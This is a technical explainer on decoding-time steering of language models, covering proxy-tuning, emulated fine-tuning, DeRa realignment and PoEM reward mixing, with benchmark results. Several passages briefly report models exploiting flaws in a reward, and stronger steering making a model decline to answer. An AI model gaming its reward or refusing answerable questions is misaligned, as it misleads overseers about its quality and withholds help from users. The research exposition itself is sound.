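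*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the reward comes at the end, the value is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(*r*/β) over all the ways the reference model might continue. Suppose a reply to the locked-car question starts with "Sure" or "Sorry", each with probability 0.5 under the small base model, and β is 1. After "Sure", that model gives sensible advice half the time, with exp(*r*) = 3, and instructions for a thief the other half, with exp(*r*) = 1, so the average is 2. After "Sorry", exp(*r*) is always 4. The average before the first token is therefore 3, so the advantage of "Sure" is ln(2/3), or −0.41, and that of "Sorry" is ln(4/3), or +0.29. The optimal model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.5 × 2/3, or 0.33.

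On this reading, a decoder can use a log-ratio immediately, without generating the rest of the response, because the log-ratio already reflects where a token is likely to lead. Rafailov and colleagues apply the result to proxy-tuning and emulated fine-tuning. They conclude that the pair of small models serves the same purpose as a critic, a model that other methods train specifically to score unfinished text during decoding.

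Their evidence that trained models behave this way is suggestive. In a summary of a post about a job offer, they changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry level to management. The log-ratios of a DPO-trained model changed mainly at the incorrect tokens. They also searched for responses that the trained model considered highly probable. Keeping five candidates at each step raised GPT-4's rate of preference for the model's summaries by 10–15%, but with more candidates the summaries became much longer and worse, which suggests that the search was exploiting flaws in the implicit reward.

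Later tests of the per-token scores gave mixed results. Yuan and colleagues used them to choose among several solutions to mathematics problems, and did better than with a reward model trained on labels for each step. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, object that training on whole responses fixes only the sum of the log-ratios, which could be divided among the tokens in many ways. On a test of locating errors in mathematical reasoning, two standard implicit reward models built on a 0.6B model scored 27.8 and 25.4 out of 100. The score rose to 39.1 when Gao and colleagues trained the log-ratios to predict success from every unfinished solution, which ordinary aligned models have not been trained to do.

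Even perfect advantages would be specific to the small model, because the value of a token depends on how the reference model would continue. Suppose the large base model follows "Sure" with sensible advice 90% of the time. The average of exp(*r*) after "Sure" is 2.8, and the token's advantage is −0.19. The small pair still supplies −0.41, so the decoder penalises "Sure" for mistakes that the large model would seldom make. Choosing token by token can therefore fail to reproduce the combined distribution over whole responses, even when the reward transfers perfectly.

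## How close does the result come to direct fine-tuning?

Some developers release the same model at several sizes, each in a base and a fine-tuned version. Researchers can then steer the large base model with the small pair and compare the result with the large fine-tuned model. The steered model scores almost as well on tests of conversation and safety. It usually falls short on mathematics and code, where it sometimes scores lower than the small fine-tuned model does on its own.

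### The Llama 2 experiments

Liu and colleagues ran this comparison on Llama 2, a family that Meta released in 2023 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They steered the 13B and 70B base models with the 7B pair at a strength of 1, gave no worked examples in the prompt, and always took the most probable token. They used four sets of prompts:

- AlpacaFarm has 805 open-ended instructions. GPT-4 compares each response with one from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and the score is the share of comparisons won.
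- GSM has 1,319 arithmetic word problems.
- ToxiGen prompts list hateful statements about a demographic group. The score is the share of continuations that a classifier rates as toxic, so lower is better.
- TruthfulQA has 817 questions, many of them misleading. Models answer once by multiple choice and once in their own words, and two classifiers judge whether each free answer is both true and informative.

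The results for the 70B model, in per cent, were as follows.

| | AlpacaFarm | GSM | ToxiGen | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | TruthfulQA, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B base | 3.7 | 9.6 | 67.4 | 42.3 | 53.9 |
| 7B chat alone | 82.5 | 23.0 | 0.0 | 55.9 | 81.3 |
| 70B base, steered | 88.0 | 32.0 | 0.0 | 59.2 | 85.1 |
| 70B chat | 90.4 | 51.8 | 0.0 | 68.3 | 79.6 |
| Share of gap closed | 97 | 53 | 100 | 65 | 121 |

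The last row gives the improvement from steering as a share of the gap between the base and chat models. On AlpacaFarm, for example, steering raised the win rate by 84.3 points, which is 97% of the 86.7-point gap. The five shares average 87%. Liu and colleagues report an average of 88.1%, slightly more than the rounded scores imply, and 91.1% for the 13B model.

In this average, the 121% on open-ended TruthfulQA partly offsets the result on GSM, where steering closed only about half the gap. Capping the TruthfulQA figure at 100% would lower the average to 83%.

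The choice of starting point matters more. The base models score badly on AlpacaFarm and GSM largely because they struggle to address the question at all. Asked how much a woman earns each day from selling her ducks' eggs, the 13B base model replied "$16" and stopped, while the steered model worked through the problem and reached the correct answer, $18. Any chat model will close much of a gap like this. By the same measure, the 7B chat model alone closes 91% of the gap on AlpacaFarm, 32% on GSM and 76% on average over the five columns. Steering the 70B model therefore closes only about 11 percentage points more of the average gap than using the small chat model alone.

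If we instead start from the 7B chat model's score, steering closes 70% of the gap to the 70B chat model on AlpacaFarm, 31% on GSM and 27% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. On the other two tests there is no gap to close, because the 7B chat model already equals or beats the 70B one.

The steered model beat the 70B chat model on open-ended TruthfulQA because more of its answers were true (92.3% against 85.8%), though it was informative about one point less often. Liu and colleagues suggest that steering may preserve knowledge that direct fine-tuning damages. But on the multiple-choice version of the same questions, the chat model picked the true answer 68.3% of the time and the steered model 59.2%. The open-ended result may partly reflect how cautiously each model words its answers.

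### Experts in a single task

Chat models are general-purpose, so Liu and colleagues also tried narrower experts. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 7B on 88,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and another on GSM's 7,500 training problems. For code, they used CodeLlama 7B Python, which Meta made by training Llama 2 7B further on code. They compared each steered model with a large model that had received the same kind of training directly.

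| | TriviaQA | GSM | CodexEval (code) | DS-1000 (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B expert alone | 55.8 | 40.6 | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| 13B base | 36.8 | 6.6 | 33.7 | 26.2 |
| 13B base, steered | 55.9 | 43.9 | 65.7 | 42.8 |
| 13B directly tuned | 59.5 | 51.0 | 78.6 | 56.9 |
| 70B base | 45.2 | 9.6 | 62.0 | 43.9 |
| 70B base, steered | 62.7 | 53.9 | 70.7 | 50.6 |
| 70B directly tuned | 63.1 | 67.9 | 89.2 | 67.6 |

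On trivia, the steered 70B model almost matched the directly tuned one and beat the 7B expert by seven points. This is consistent with the large model supplying the facts and the small pair supplying the form of the answer. Form matters a lot here because only an exact match with a listed answer counts as correct. On GSM, the steered 70B model scored 53.9, slightly above Meta's 70B chat model but 14 points below the 70B model fine-tuned on the same problems. Over 99.7% of the steered models' solutions put the final answer after four hash marks, a convention of the training data that only the small expert had learned. A small model's correction can therefore turn a token that the large model would almost never produce into the most probable one.

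The code results are much weaker. The steered 13B model scored 65.7 on CodexEval, below the 68.9 of the 7B expert alone. That difference is about five of the 164 problems and could be chance. But on DS-1000, the steered 13B model was almost 11 points behind the expert, or about 22 of the 200 problems tested. Even the steered 70B model did worse than the 7B expert on that test, and on both tests it closed only about 30% of the gap to the directly tuned 70B model. Liu and colleagues suspect that extra general pretraining adds little to a model already specialised in code.

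The last experiment used GPT-3.5, whose weights are private, as the target and tested it on a multiple-choice news quiz with many questions about events after the model's training data ended. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B further on news articles, which raised its own accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. They then added the difference between the trained and original 7B models' scores to GPT-3.5's scores for the four answer letters, which raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. The gain is small, and the conditions were favourable, since the researchers had found the articles by searching for the quiz questions. But both small models were far less accurate than GPT-3.5, so the gain can't have come simply from a better model's answers overriding its own.

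### Emulated fine-tuning, with GPT-4 as judge

Mitchell and colleagues measured progress from the higher starting point, scoring the small fine-tuned model as 0 and the large fine-tuned model as 1. A steered model therefore gets no credit for what the small model can already do. They drew 256 prompts from a set of everyday chatbot requests and another 256 from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. In each of three model families, they used a 7B pair to steer a larger target: Llama 1 65B, Llama 2 70B and Falcon 180B. GPT-4 checked each response for factual errors and estimated how likely a critical user would be to find it satisfactory.

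Steering the large base model captured nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy, averaged over model families and prompt sets. Helpfulness also improved, but by less. The accuracy figure is more impressive than a similar share in the Llama 2 table above, because almost none of it can come from the large model just learning to answer the question. However, the average includes Llama 1, for which the fine-tuned models were Vicuna models with at most 33 billion parameters, so there was no fine-tuned version of the 65B target to compare with.

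The result also depends on GPT-4's ability to spot factual errors. To check this, Mitchell and colleagues had GPT-4 and crowdworkers assess the same 100 responses to ELI5 questions. The two agreed on whether a response contained any error only 61% of the time. GPT-4 found errors in about half the responses, so random guessing would have produced agreement about half the time. The researchers examined 30 of the disagreements themselves and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them, with a standard error of 7.8 points.

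If GPT-4 and the crowdworkers were right whenever they agreed, GPT-4 was right about 91% of the time and the crowdworkers about 70%. The true figures are probably lower, because both could miss the same error. An automatic judge this accurate can detect a large average difference between models, but the 70% is best read as a rough estimate. For helpfulness, the study relied on earlier research that had validated GPT-4 as a judge.

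### How many tokens change

In Liu and colleagues' experiments with chat models, steering changed the most probable token at 13.5% of positions on GSM and at 17% to 25% on the other three tests. On GSM, it had more influence on the tokens that set up equations than on those that gave the results.

This may help explain the modest score on GSM. Setting up the right equation is the hard part of a word problem, and the steered model depends most during this step on the difference between two 7B models, neither of which is good at arithmetic reasoning.

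Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which rewards a model for correct final answers, changes fewer tokens than chat training does. *RAST* reports an experiment with 50 solutions written by a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B trained this way. When the base model was fed each solution one token at a time, its most probable next token matched the solution's at 95.2% of positions. The exceptions were mostly words that start a new approach, go back over a step or check a result, such as "instead". Steering the base model with a small pair raised the match to 96.4%, which removed about a quarter of the disagreements.

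*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar figure, with the trained and untrained models preferring different tokens at about 4% of positions. Its decoder takes the trained model's choice at those positions and samples from the base model everywhere else. This requires a trained version of the same model, so the decoder helps researchers study what training changed but doesn't remove the need for training. Still, if the two models differ at so few positions, a pair of small models has to get relatively few tokens right to be useful.

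### Transferring long reasoning

Since 2024, developers have trained models to write long chains of reasoning in which they try several approaches and correct their own mistakes. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* tests whether a pair of small models can transfer this behaviour to a larger one. Its method, ThinkLogit, uses the proxy-tuning formula. The target is Qwen2.5-32B, and the expert is R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The anti-expert is the expert before that fine-tuning, a 1.5B mathematics model.

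The tests are three sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023), the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench). Each score is the average over eight attempts per problem.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B expert alone | 16.2 | 18.8 | 51.2 | 47.5 | 28.9 | 36.2 | 33.1 |
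| 32B target | 14.6 | 8.3 | 57.2 | 44.7 | 36.9 | 48.3 | 35.0 |
| 32B target, steered | 22.5 | 19.2 | 62.2 | 55.3 | 41.8 | 54.1 | 42.5 |
| s1.1-32B | 32.9 | 25.4 | 70.0 | 72.2 | 51.9 | 58.0 | 51.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45.8 | 35.0 | 76.9 | 72.7 | 55.6 | 75.4 | 60.2 |

The expert and the target have similar averages, and the steered model beats both by more than seven points. The expert alone therefore can't account for the steered model's score, as it largely could on AlpacaFarm. The exception is AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. On that test, the steered model got only one more answer right than the expert in 240 attempts.

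The last two rows show 32B models trained directly for reasoning. Steering closed 30% of the gap to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was trained on 800,000 examples, and 45% of the gap to s1.1-32B, which was trained on only 1,000. The second comparison matters more in practice, because anyone able to fine-tune a 32B model on 1,000 examples would get a much better reasoner that way than by steering.

Steering lengthened the 32B model's responses and also changed their content. Words associated with backtracking and checking, which the model hardly used before, became common. Two simpler ways of producing longer reasoning generally gave lower accuracy than ThinkLogit. One replaces the end of the response with the word "Wait", and the other puts a long worked example in the prompt. With the first, the model often kept restating the same conclusion.

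The reasoning can still go wrong in ways that look like a mismatch between the models. One problem involves working out who wins a game in which players take one or four tokens from a pile. The steered model correctly worked out that a pile of 21 is a winning position, but then listed 21 among the losing ones. This error hid the pattern in the other positions, so the model went back to working through the game one pile size at a time, which was impractical for piles of up to 2,024.

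An earlier version of the same paper also reports that steering from the first token led to repetitive text and the lowest accuracy. The experimenters therefore let the target model write the first 100 tokens without steering. With chat models, by contrast, steering changes the earliest tokens most often.

Using a stronger expert, a 7B reasoning model instead of the 1.5B one, raised the steered target's score from 22.5 to 35.8 on AIME 2024 and from 62.2 to 69.9 on AMC. The comparison omits the 7B model's own score, but *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 56.7 for R1-Distill-7B alone on AIME 2024. The 56.7 and the 35.8 are not directly comparable because the test conditions differed, and the 1.5B model scored 28.5 in that paper but only 16.2 in the ThinkLogit tests. Still, the 7B model may well have scored higher alone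 than the model it guided, which was more than four times its size.

In the opposite case, where a weak expert steers a strong target, the gains are smaller but more informative. DeepScaleR, a 1.5B model trained further with reinforcement learning, scored 30.0 on AIME 2024. Using it to steer R1-Distill-Qwen-32B raised the larger model's score from 45.8 to 47.5 on AIME 2024 and from 35.0 to 37.9 on AIME 2025. The gains amount to four and seven more correct answers, out of 240 attempts on each benchmark, so they are only weak evidence of an effect.

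### Comparisons with matched training

ThinkLogit compares the steered model with models trained on different data, so it's hard to separate the loss in transfer from the difference in training. RAST avoids this by using Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, all trained with the same reinforcement learning on mathematics. Steering the 32B base model with a 14B pair recovered 84.8% of the gain from training the 32B model directly, averaged over six mathematics tests. A 7B pair recovered 63.4%. For a 1.5B pair, the published accuracies imply about 27%, though the prompt didn't match the one used to train the small model.

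The average accuracies behind the 84.8% were 45.3 for the 32B base model, 56.2 for the steered model and 58.8 for the directly trained one. The trained 14B model scored 53.5 on its own. The steered model's average was therefore about halfway between those of the trained 14B and 32B models, and it beat the 14B model on all six tests. On AIME 2024, the hardest of the six, the base model scored 3.3, the steered model 18.3 and the directly trained model 27.6. When the models had up to 32 attempts at each problem, the steered model solved at least as many problems as the trained 32B model on every test.

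Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, where they tested proxy-tuning as a baseline for their own method. They fine-tuned small models on 11 datasets for classifying text, answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another, and used each to steer a second model. The table gives average accuracy.

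| Target (small pair) | Target untuned | Target steered | Target fully fine-tuned | Small model fully fine-tuned, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B (7B) | 55.9 | 84.9 | 88.6 | 85.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 (7B v0.1) | 77.2 | 81.9 | 90.4 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3 14B (8B) | 84.9 | 84.0 | 92.6 | 90.8 |
| R1-Distill 32B (14B) | 79.3 | 87.5 | 94.1 | 90.8 |

On Llama 2, steering closed 89% of the gap to direct fine-tuning, much as in the original experiments. On the newer R1-Distill models it closed 55%, and on Qwen3 it made the target model slightly worse. In every comparison, the fully fine-tuned small model was more accurate on its own than the steered target model.

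The regrouped formula may explain why Qwen3 did so badly. Steering adds the difference between the two untuned models to the small fine-tuned model. On these tasks the untuned 14B model was no better than the untuned 8B one, which averaged 85.6, so the difference between them acted mostly as noise. The Mistral pair is similar because both models have 7 billion parameters. These datasets also favour the small model, because each has a fixed set of possible answers and its own training examples, and broad knowledge matters less than in conversation.

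Much of the loss seems to arise because the small expert is trained alone and only later combined with the target and the small base model. A variant called consistent proxy tuning combines all three during training. At each step, it adds the target's logits to the expert's, subtracts the small base model's, and adjusts only the expert to make the combined prediction correct. In Xie and colleagues' tests, this raised the Qwen3 14B result from 84.0 to 91.8, just short of full fine-tuning, but it requires the target to score every training example. Xie and colleagues' own method uses a statistical model to predict most of those scores, and it reached 92.1 while querying the target for under 2% of the examples.

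A variant of ThinkLogit trains the small expert on pairs of solutions, one from the expert and one from the target, where only one is correct. This raised the average score over the six tests from 42.5 to 43.5 but lowered the programming score, probably because all the training pairs came from mathematics problems.

Feng and colleagues use the difference to train the large model instead of steering it. The large model writes its own solutions, and each token is scored by how much reinforcement learning raised its log-probability in a small model. Training makes high-scoring tokens more likely and penalises divergence from the large model's starting point. Ideally, this would produce the combined distribution over whole responses that emulated fine-tuning aims for. With a 1.5B pair, the score of Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024 rose from 72.5 to 77.6 and that of R1-Distill-7B from 56.7 to 63.1, although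 the trained 1.5B model scored only 51.3. Training R1-Distill-7B to imitate the trained 1.5B model directly, without subtracting the untrained version, lowered its score to about 50.

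## What happens when the difference is scaled or several are mixed?

Most of the experiments so far added a single logit difference at a strength of 1. Changing the strength approximates training with a different KL penalty, and adding several differences approximates training on a weighted sum of rewards. Both are exact if the models are optimal for their rewards. Researchers have tested both approximations on real models by training the models that the arithmetic is supposed to imitate.

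### Strength as a KL penalty

Developers have to choose β, the penalty per nat of divergence from the reference model, before training starts. Training barely changes the model if β is too high, and the model exploits flaws in the reward if β is too low. Finding a good value usually takes several training runs. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* introduces DeRa, a method for trying other values during decoding, using one aligned model and its reference model.

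The proof starts from the optimal distribution for a KL penalty weight of β, which is the reference model's distribution multiplied by exp(*r*/β) and renormalised. Suppose we want the optimum for a weight of β/λ instead.

1. Replacing β with β/λ turns exp(*r*/β) into exp(λ*r*/β), which is exp(*r*/β) raised to the power λ.
2. For the model already trained at β, exp(*r*/β) equals Z × aligned(*y*) / reference(*y*).
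3. Substituting this brings in a factor of Z to the power λ. It is the same for every response to a prompt, so renormalising removes it.

The result is

realigned(*y*) ∝ reference(*y*) × ( aligned(*y*) / reference(*y*) )^λ = reference(*y*)^(1−λ) × aligned(*y*)^λ

where ∝ means "equal after renormalising". This is a geometric mixture of the two models. Models that are optimal for the same reward at different prices are all mixtures of this kind, so in principle one aligned model is enough to reconstruct the rest.

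The example of three complete replies to the locked-car question had a β of 1. Other strengths give the following results.

| Strength λ | Equivalent β | "Sure" | "Sorry" | "That" | Expected reward | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
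| 2 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 1.07 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 1.38 | 1.59 |

Each further gain in reward comes with a larger increase in divergence than the last. Raising λ from 2 to 10 increases the reward by 0.31 and the divergence by 1.11 nats.

DeRa applies the mixture at each token, which only approximates the distribution over whole responses. It needs two models rather than three, because the reference model is both the target and the anti-expert. With λ between 0 and 1, every combined logit lies between the two models' logits. Above 1, the decoder extrapolates, so at λ = 2 it doubles the aligned model's logits and subtracts the reference model's. The proof also covers extrapolation, but it assumes that the aligned model is exactly optimal, and extrapolation magnifies any deviation from the optimum.

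The same algebra applies when a larger base model replaces the reference model, as in proxy-tuning. Raising λ then reduces the penalty for departing from that larger model.

### Comparisons with retrained models

The first test of DeRa used a small summarisation model and an artificial reward, which was 0 for summaries of 40 to 50 tokens and −1 for all others. The researchers trained the model once with β = 0.1, used DeRa to realign it at several strengths, and retrained it at each equivalent β for comparison. The realigned and retrained models earned similar rewards and wrote summaries of similar lengths. With a lower β, or the equivalent DeRa strength, both earned more reward but wrote worse summaries, according to Google's PaLM 2, which acted as judge.

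The second test used a reward model trained on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. Strengths ran from 0.5 to 10, equivalent to β from 0.2 down to 0.01, and PaLM 2 compared the summaries of 1,000 posts. Realigned and retrained models had similar win rates, even at strengths above 1. Both did better with β below the original 0.1, so the DeRa results correctly indicated that the original penalty was too strong.

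The results were less favourable on a second measure, which was how often a model gave the summary people preferred in a pair the higher average log-probability per token. The gap between realigned and retrained models widened as λ rose, and *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* concludes that the approximation is poor when λ exceeds 1. A judge may thus rate two models' summaries about equally even though the models assign quite different probabilities to the same text.

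DeRa may be most useful for deciding which model to train. Zephyr-7B is an open chat model trained by DPO with β = 0.1. The researchers varied λ from 0 to 2 and had GPT-4 grade the answers to 160 questions. The best score came at about λ = 1, but λ = 0.5 was nearly as good. They then retrained the model once at the equivalent β of 0.2. Its average grade was 7.23 out of 10, against 7.37 for the original, but it scored 30.0% on the GSM arithmetic word problems, against 12.7% for the original and 36.5% for the reference model.

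When λ is high, the text breaks down. Asked how to make a fake credit card, Zephyr's reference model listed the steps. At λ = 1/6 the response condemned crime but still offered a general overview, and at λ = 1 it advised against the idea. At λ = 10 it still refused, but words ran together and capital letters appeared in odd places. In another example, the model had to turn a list of arguments about student debt into prose without adding anything. At λ = 0.011 it added a claim about low-income borrowers. At λ = 2 it added nothing, and at λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters.

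These are single examples, so they don't establish a safe maximum, but the arithmetic suggests why coherence suffers. At λ = 10, a token whose probability doubled in training has its weight multiplied by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Small accidental effects of training become large, which is also why researchers use strengths above 1 to look for unwanted effects.

### How much strength is best?

Liu and colleagues varied the strength of proxy-tuning from 0.2 to 2.0 on the open-ended TruthfulQA questions. The share of true answers rose over the whole range, but the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4 and then fell. They suggest that a little of the chat model's influence helps the base model address the question, while more makes the model decline to answer. A refusal contains no false claim, so it can raise the share of true answers while lowering the share of informative ones. The strength of 1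 in their main experiments is therefore a convention, and the best value depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

One can also scale the other difference in the regrouped formula, the large base model's logits minus the small base model's. Xie and colleagues do this when they train the small expert together with the other two models. They recommend using the same multiplier in training and in use, between about 0.6 and 1.4. With a much larger multiplier, the expert relies too heavily on the target model during training and picks up that model's errors.

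### Mixing several rewards

A chatbot's developers may want it to be both helpful and harmless, and different users may want different balances. Suppose the developers have trained several aligned models from the same reference model with the same β, each on a different reward. They want the model that is optimal for a weighted sum of the rewards, *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … .

Each reward divided by β equals the log-ratio of its aligned model to the reference model, plus a constant for the prompt. The weighted sum of rewards divided by β is therefore the weighted sum of the log-ratios, plus another constant that renormalising removes. In logits, this gives

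mixed logits = reference logits + *w*₁ × (first aligned − reference) + *w*₂ × (second aligned − reference) + …

If the weights sum to 1, the reference model's logits cancel, leaving a weighted average of the aligned models' logits. The decoder then doesn't need to run the reference model.

In the locked-car example, suppose the existing aligned model is the harmless one and a second model has learned to be helpful. Weighting the two equally gives the following.

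| | "Sure" | "Sorry" | "That" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful model | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Harmless model | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Square root of the product | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| After renormalising | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.45 |

"That" becomes the most likely reply, with a higher probability than either model gives it, because it is the only reply that has a substantial probability under both models. Averaging the probabilities would have left it at 0.40.

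Mitchell and colleagues mixed two Llama 2 7B models at decoding time, one trained by DPO on preferences for helpful responses and the other on preferences for harmless ones. As they shifted weight from one to the other, GPT-4's ratings of helpfulness and harm changed smoothly. They then used the same mixture to steer the 70B base model, which gave a better trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness than the 7B model had. They didn't train any models on the mixed reward for comparison.

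### Multi-objective decoding

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares combining aligned models at decoding time with retraining a model on a weighted sum of the rewards. Its decoder averages the aligned models' logits with the chosen weights and takes the top token. On summaries of Reddit posts, scored for quality and faithfulness, the decoder generally earned higher rewards than the retrained models. Retraining balanced harmlessness and humour better in an assistant, and did slightly better on a safety test.

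Reward models produced these scores, and researchers usually check whether a method has exploited a reward model's flaws by measuring the KL divergence from the reference model. Shi and colleagues couldn't do this because their decoder always takes the top token, so it doesn't define a distribution to measure. They give example responses instead.

They also mixed three existing models of different sizes: a 7B model trained on code, a 13B model trained for safety and a 13B model trained on general feedback. The table gives percentages, with the weights in the same order as the models listed here.

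| | Reasoning (BBH) | Arithmetic (GSM) | Toxic responses | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code model | 49.1 | 33.0 | 5.0 | 41.7 |
| Safety model | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 26.2 |
| Feedback model | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| Mixture 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 22.0 |
| Mixture 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 55.0 | 49.0 | 0.6 | 35.4 |
| Mixture 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 0.6 | 45.1 |

The last mixture beats the code model on all four measures, although it solves only about six more of the 164 code problems. The equal mixture is worse at code than any of the three models alone. Models of different sizes can't share a reference model, so the derivation doesn't cover this experiment, and nothing guarantees that a mixture will fall between its components.

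The theory also shows why mixing depends on the KL penalty. Suppose training used no penalty, so each model always gives the reply that scores highest on its own reward. Reply A scores 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, and reply B scores the reverse. Of two other replies, C and D, one scores 0.5 on both rewards and the other scores 0 on both. With equal weights, A and B average 0, so the reply that scores 0.5 is best. But the first model always answers A and the second always answers B, so their outputs do not show whether C or D is the best reply.

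Shi and colleagues prove that any method of combining the models can fail in this way unless the penalty's slope becomes infinite as a reply's probability approaches zero. The KL penalty meets this condition and keeps every reply possible, so the probabilities of even unlikely replies reflect their rewards. Some other penalties also meet it but lead to different formulas. For example, if the KL divergence is reversed, the decoder takes a weighted harmonic mean of the probabilities instead of a geometric one.

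Real models fall short of the optimum, but a further theorem bounds how much this lowers the mixture's score on the training objective. If each model's log-probability for every response is within *L* of the optimal model's, the mixture scores at most 2*e*^*C* × *L* below the best possible, where *C* is an upper limit on the KL divergence between the reference model and the aligned ones. The guarantee is weak for long responses, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens and small errors can add up to a large *L*.

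### Averaging parameters instead of logits

Averaging the models' parameters takes less compute at decoding time than combining their logits, because it produces a single model the same size as each original. The models must have the same architecture and starting point.

Averaging logits works better than averaging parameters in the experiments that compare them. Shi and colleagues report that it gave a 12.8% higher overall reward when helpfulness, harmlessness and humour were weighted equally. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* likewise reports that averaging the parameters of Zephyr and its reference model gave worse answers than averaging their logits.

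Shi and colleagues prove that in some cases no weighted average of the parameters gives the optimal model. If the models differ only in their final linear layer, averaging their parameters is equivalent to averaging their logits. This equivalence can fail when earlier layers differ. For example, an attention layer, which determines how much each token draws on the others, depends on the product of two matrices. Reversing the signs of both matrices doesn't change their product or the model's behavior, but averaging the reversed matrices with the originals gives zeros. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point probably don't differ this drastically, which may be why averaging their parameters works.

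The contrast is sharper with negative weights, which steer the output away from a reward. Shi and colleagues gave a model trained for better answers a weight of 5 and one trained for safer answers a weight of −4. Averaging the models' logits produced fluent but much more harmful text, and the harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88. Averaging their parameters with the same weights produced one word over and over.

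### Fitting the weights to a new reward

These methods require someone to choose the weights. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* avoids the choice by finding the weights that would give the lowest total reward and maximising the reward in that worst case. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) ask whether models already trained on various rewards can be used to predict the model that reinforcement learning would produce on a new reward.

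Their method, PoEM, fits the weights as follows.

1. Collect several responses to each of a few hundred prompts, and score them with the new reward.
2. Compute each expert's log-ratio to the reference model for every response.
3. Subtract each prompt's average from the scores and the log-ratios, to remove the constant for that prompt.
4. Use linear regression to find the weights that best predict the scores from the log-ratios.
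5. Generate text with the mixed-logits formula and these weights.

The method doesn't need the rewards the experts were trained on, but if they are available, the regression can use them in place of the log-ratios. About 100 prompts with four responses each gave nearly the same weights as the full set of 323.

Before generating any text, one can check how well the regression predicts the new reward on held-out prompts. Hamidieh and colleagues use the term "coverage" for the share of variation that the regression explains. If coverage is low, the experts have probably not learned what the new reward requires, and one can either train another expert or give up on the prediction.

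After the weights are fitted, the overall strength must still be set. Some training methods discard the scale of the reward. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, divides rewards by their spread within each prompt, and DPO uses only which response was preferred. Every model trained this way moves about equally far from the reference model, whatever its reward. Averaging several experts' log-ratios produces a smaller shift, because differences between the experts partly cancel. For instance, the average of four uncorrelated log-ratios of equal size is half as large as each one.

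Hamidieh and colleagues therefore multiply the combined correction by a strength that restores its typical size:

λ = √( weighted average of the experts' squared sizes / squared size of their weighted average )

This equals 1 for identical experts and 2 for the four uncorrelated ones. It was 1.29, 1.63 and 2.00 in three of their mixtures, which had two, four and eight rewards respectively. They leave λ at 1 for experts trained with PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, because their version of PPO preserves the reward's scale.

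### How well does PoEM predict trained models?

Most of the tests used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Twenty of the rewards were simple functions of the text, such as readability, vocabulary diversity and average sentence length, and others came from reward models. The first set of tests used weighted sums of the experts' own rewards, for which the theory is exact, and compared each prediction with a model trained on the same sum.

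| Experts | Weighted sums tested | Reward error, fitted weights | Reward error, true weights | Relative KL | Closer than the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 text rewards, GRPO | 32 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 32 of 32 |
| 20 text rewards, DPO | 32 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 1.05 | 13 of 32 |
| 4 reward models, PPO | 8 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 8 of 8 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, PPO | 3 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 3 of 3 |

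The figures are medians. A reward error of 0 means the prediction matches the trained model's gain in reward, and 1 means it is as far off as the reference model. The relative KL is the trained model's divergence from the prediction divided by its divergence from the reference model, so a value below 1 means the prediction is closer to the trained model than the reference model is. The last two columns use the true weights.

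Training varies from run to run. Hamidieh and colleagues repeated nine of the GRPO runs with a different random seed. The repeat runs had the same median reward error as PoEM with the true weights, but were more accurate than PoEM in six of the nine cases. The DPO results show why both reward and distribution are worth measuring. The prediction earned about the right reward, but in most cases its distribution was further from the trained model's than the reference model's was. One possible reason is that DPO trains on fixed responses, while GRPO and PPO train on responses the model generates itself.

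PoEM also predicted trade-offs within a task. For models rewarded for both correct answers and short solutions on mathematics problems, PoEM came within 1.3 percentage points of the trained model's accuracy and within 15 tokens of its average length. The best single expert was off by as much as 10 points or 88 tokens.

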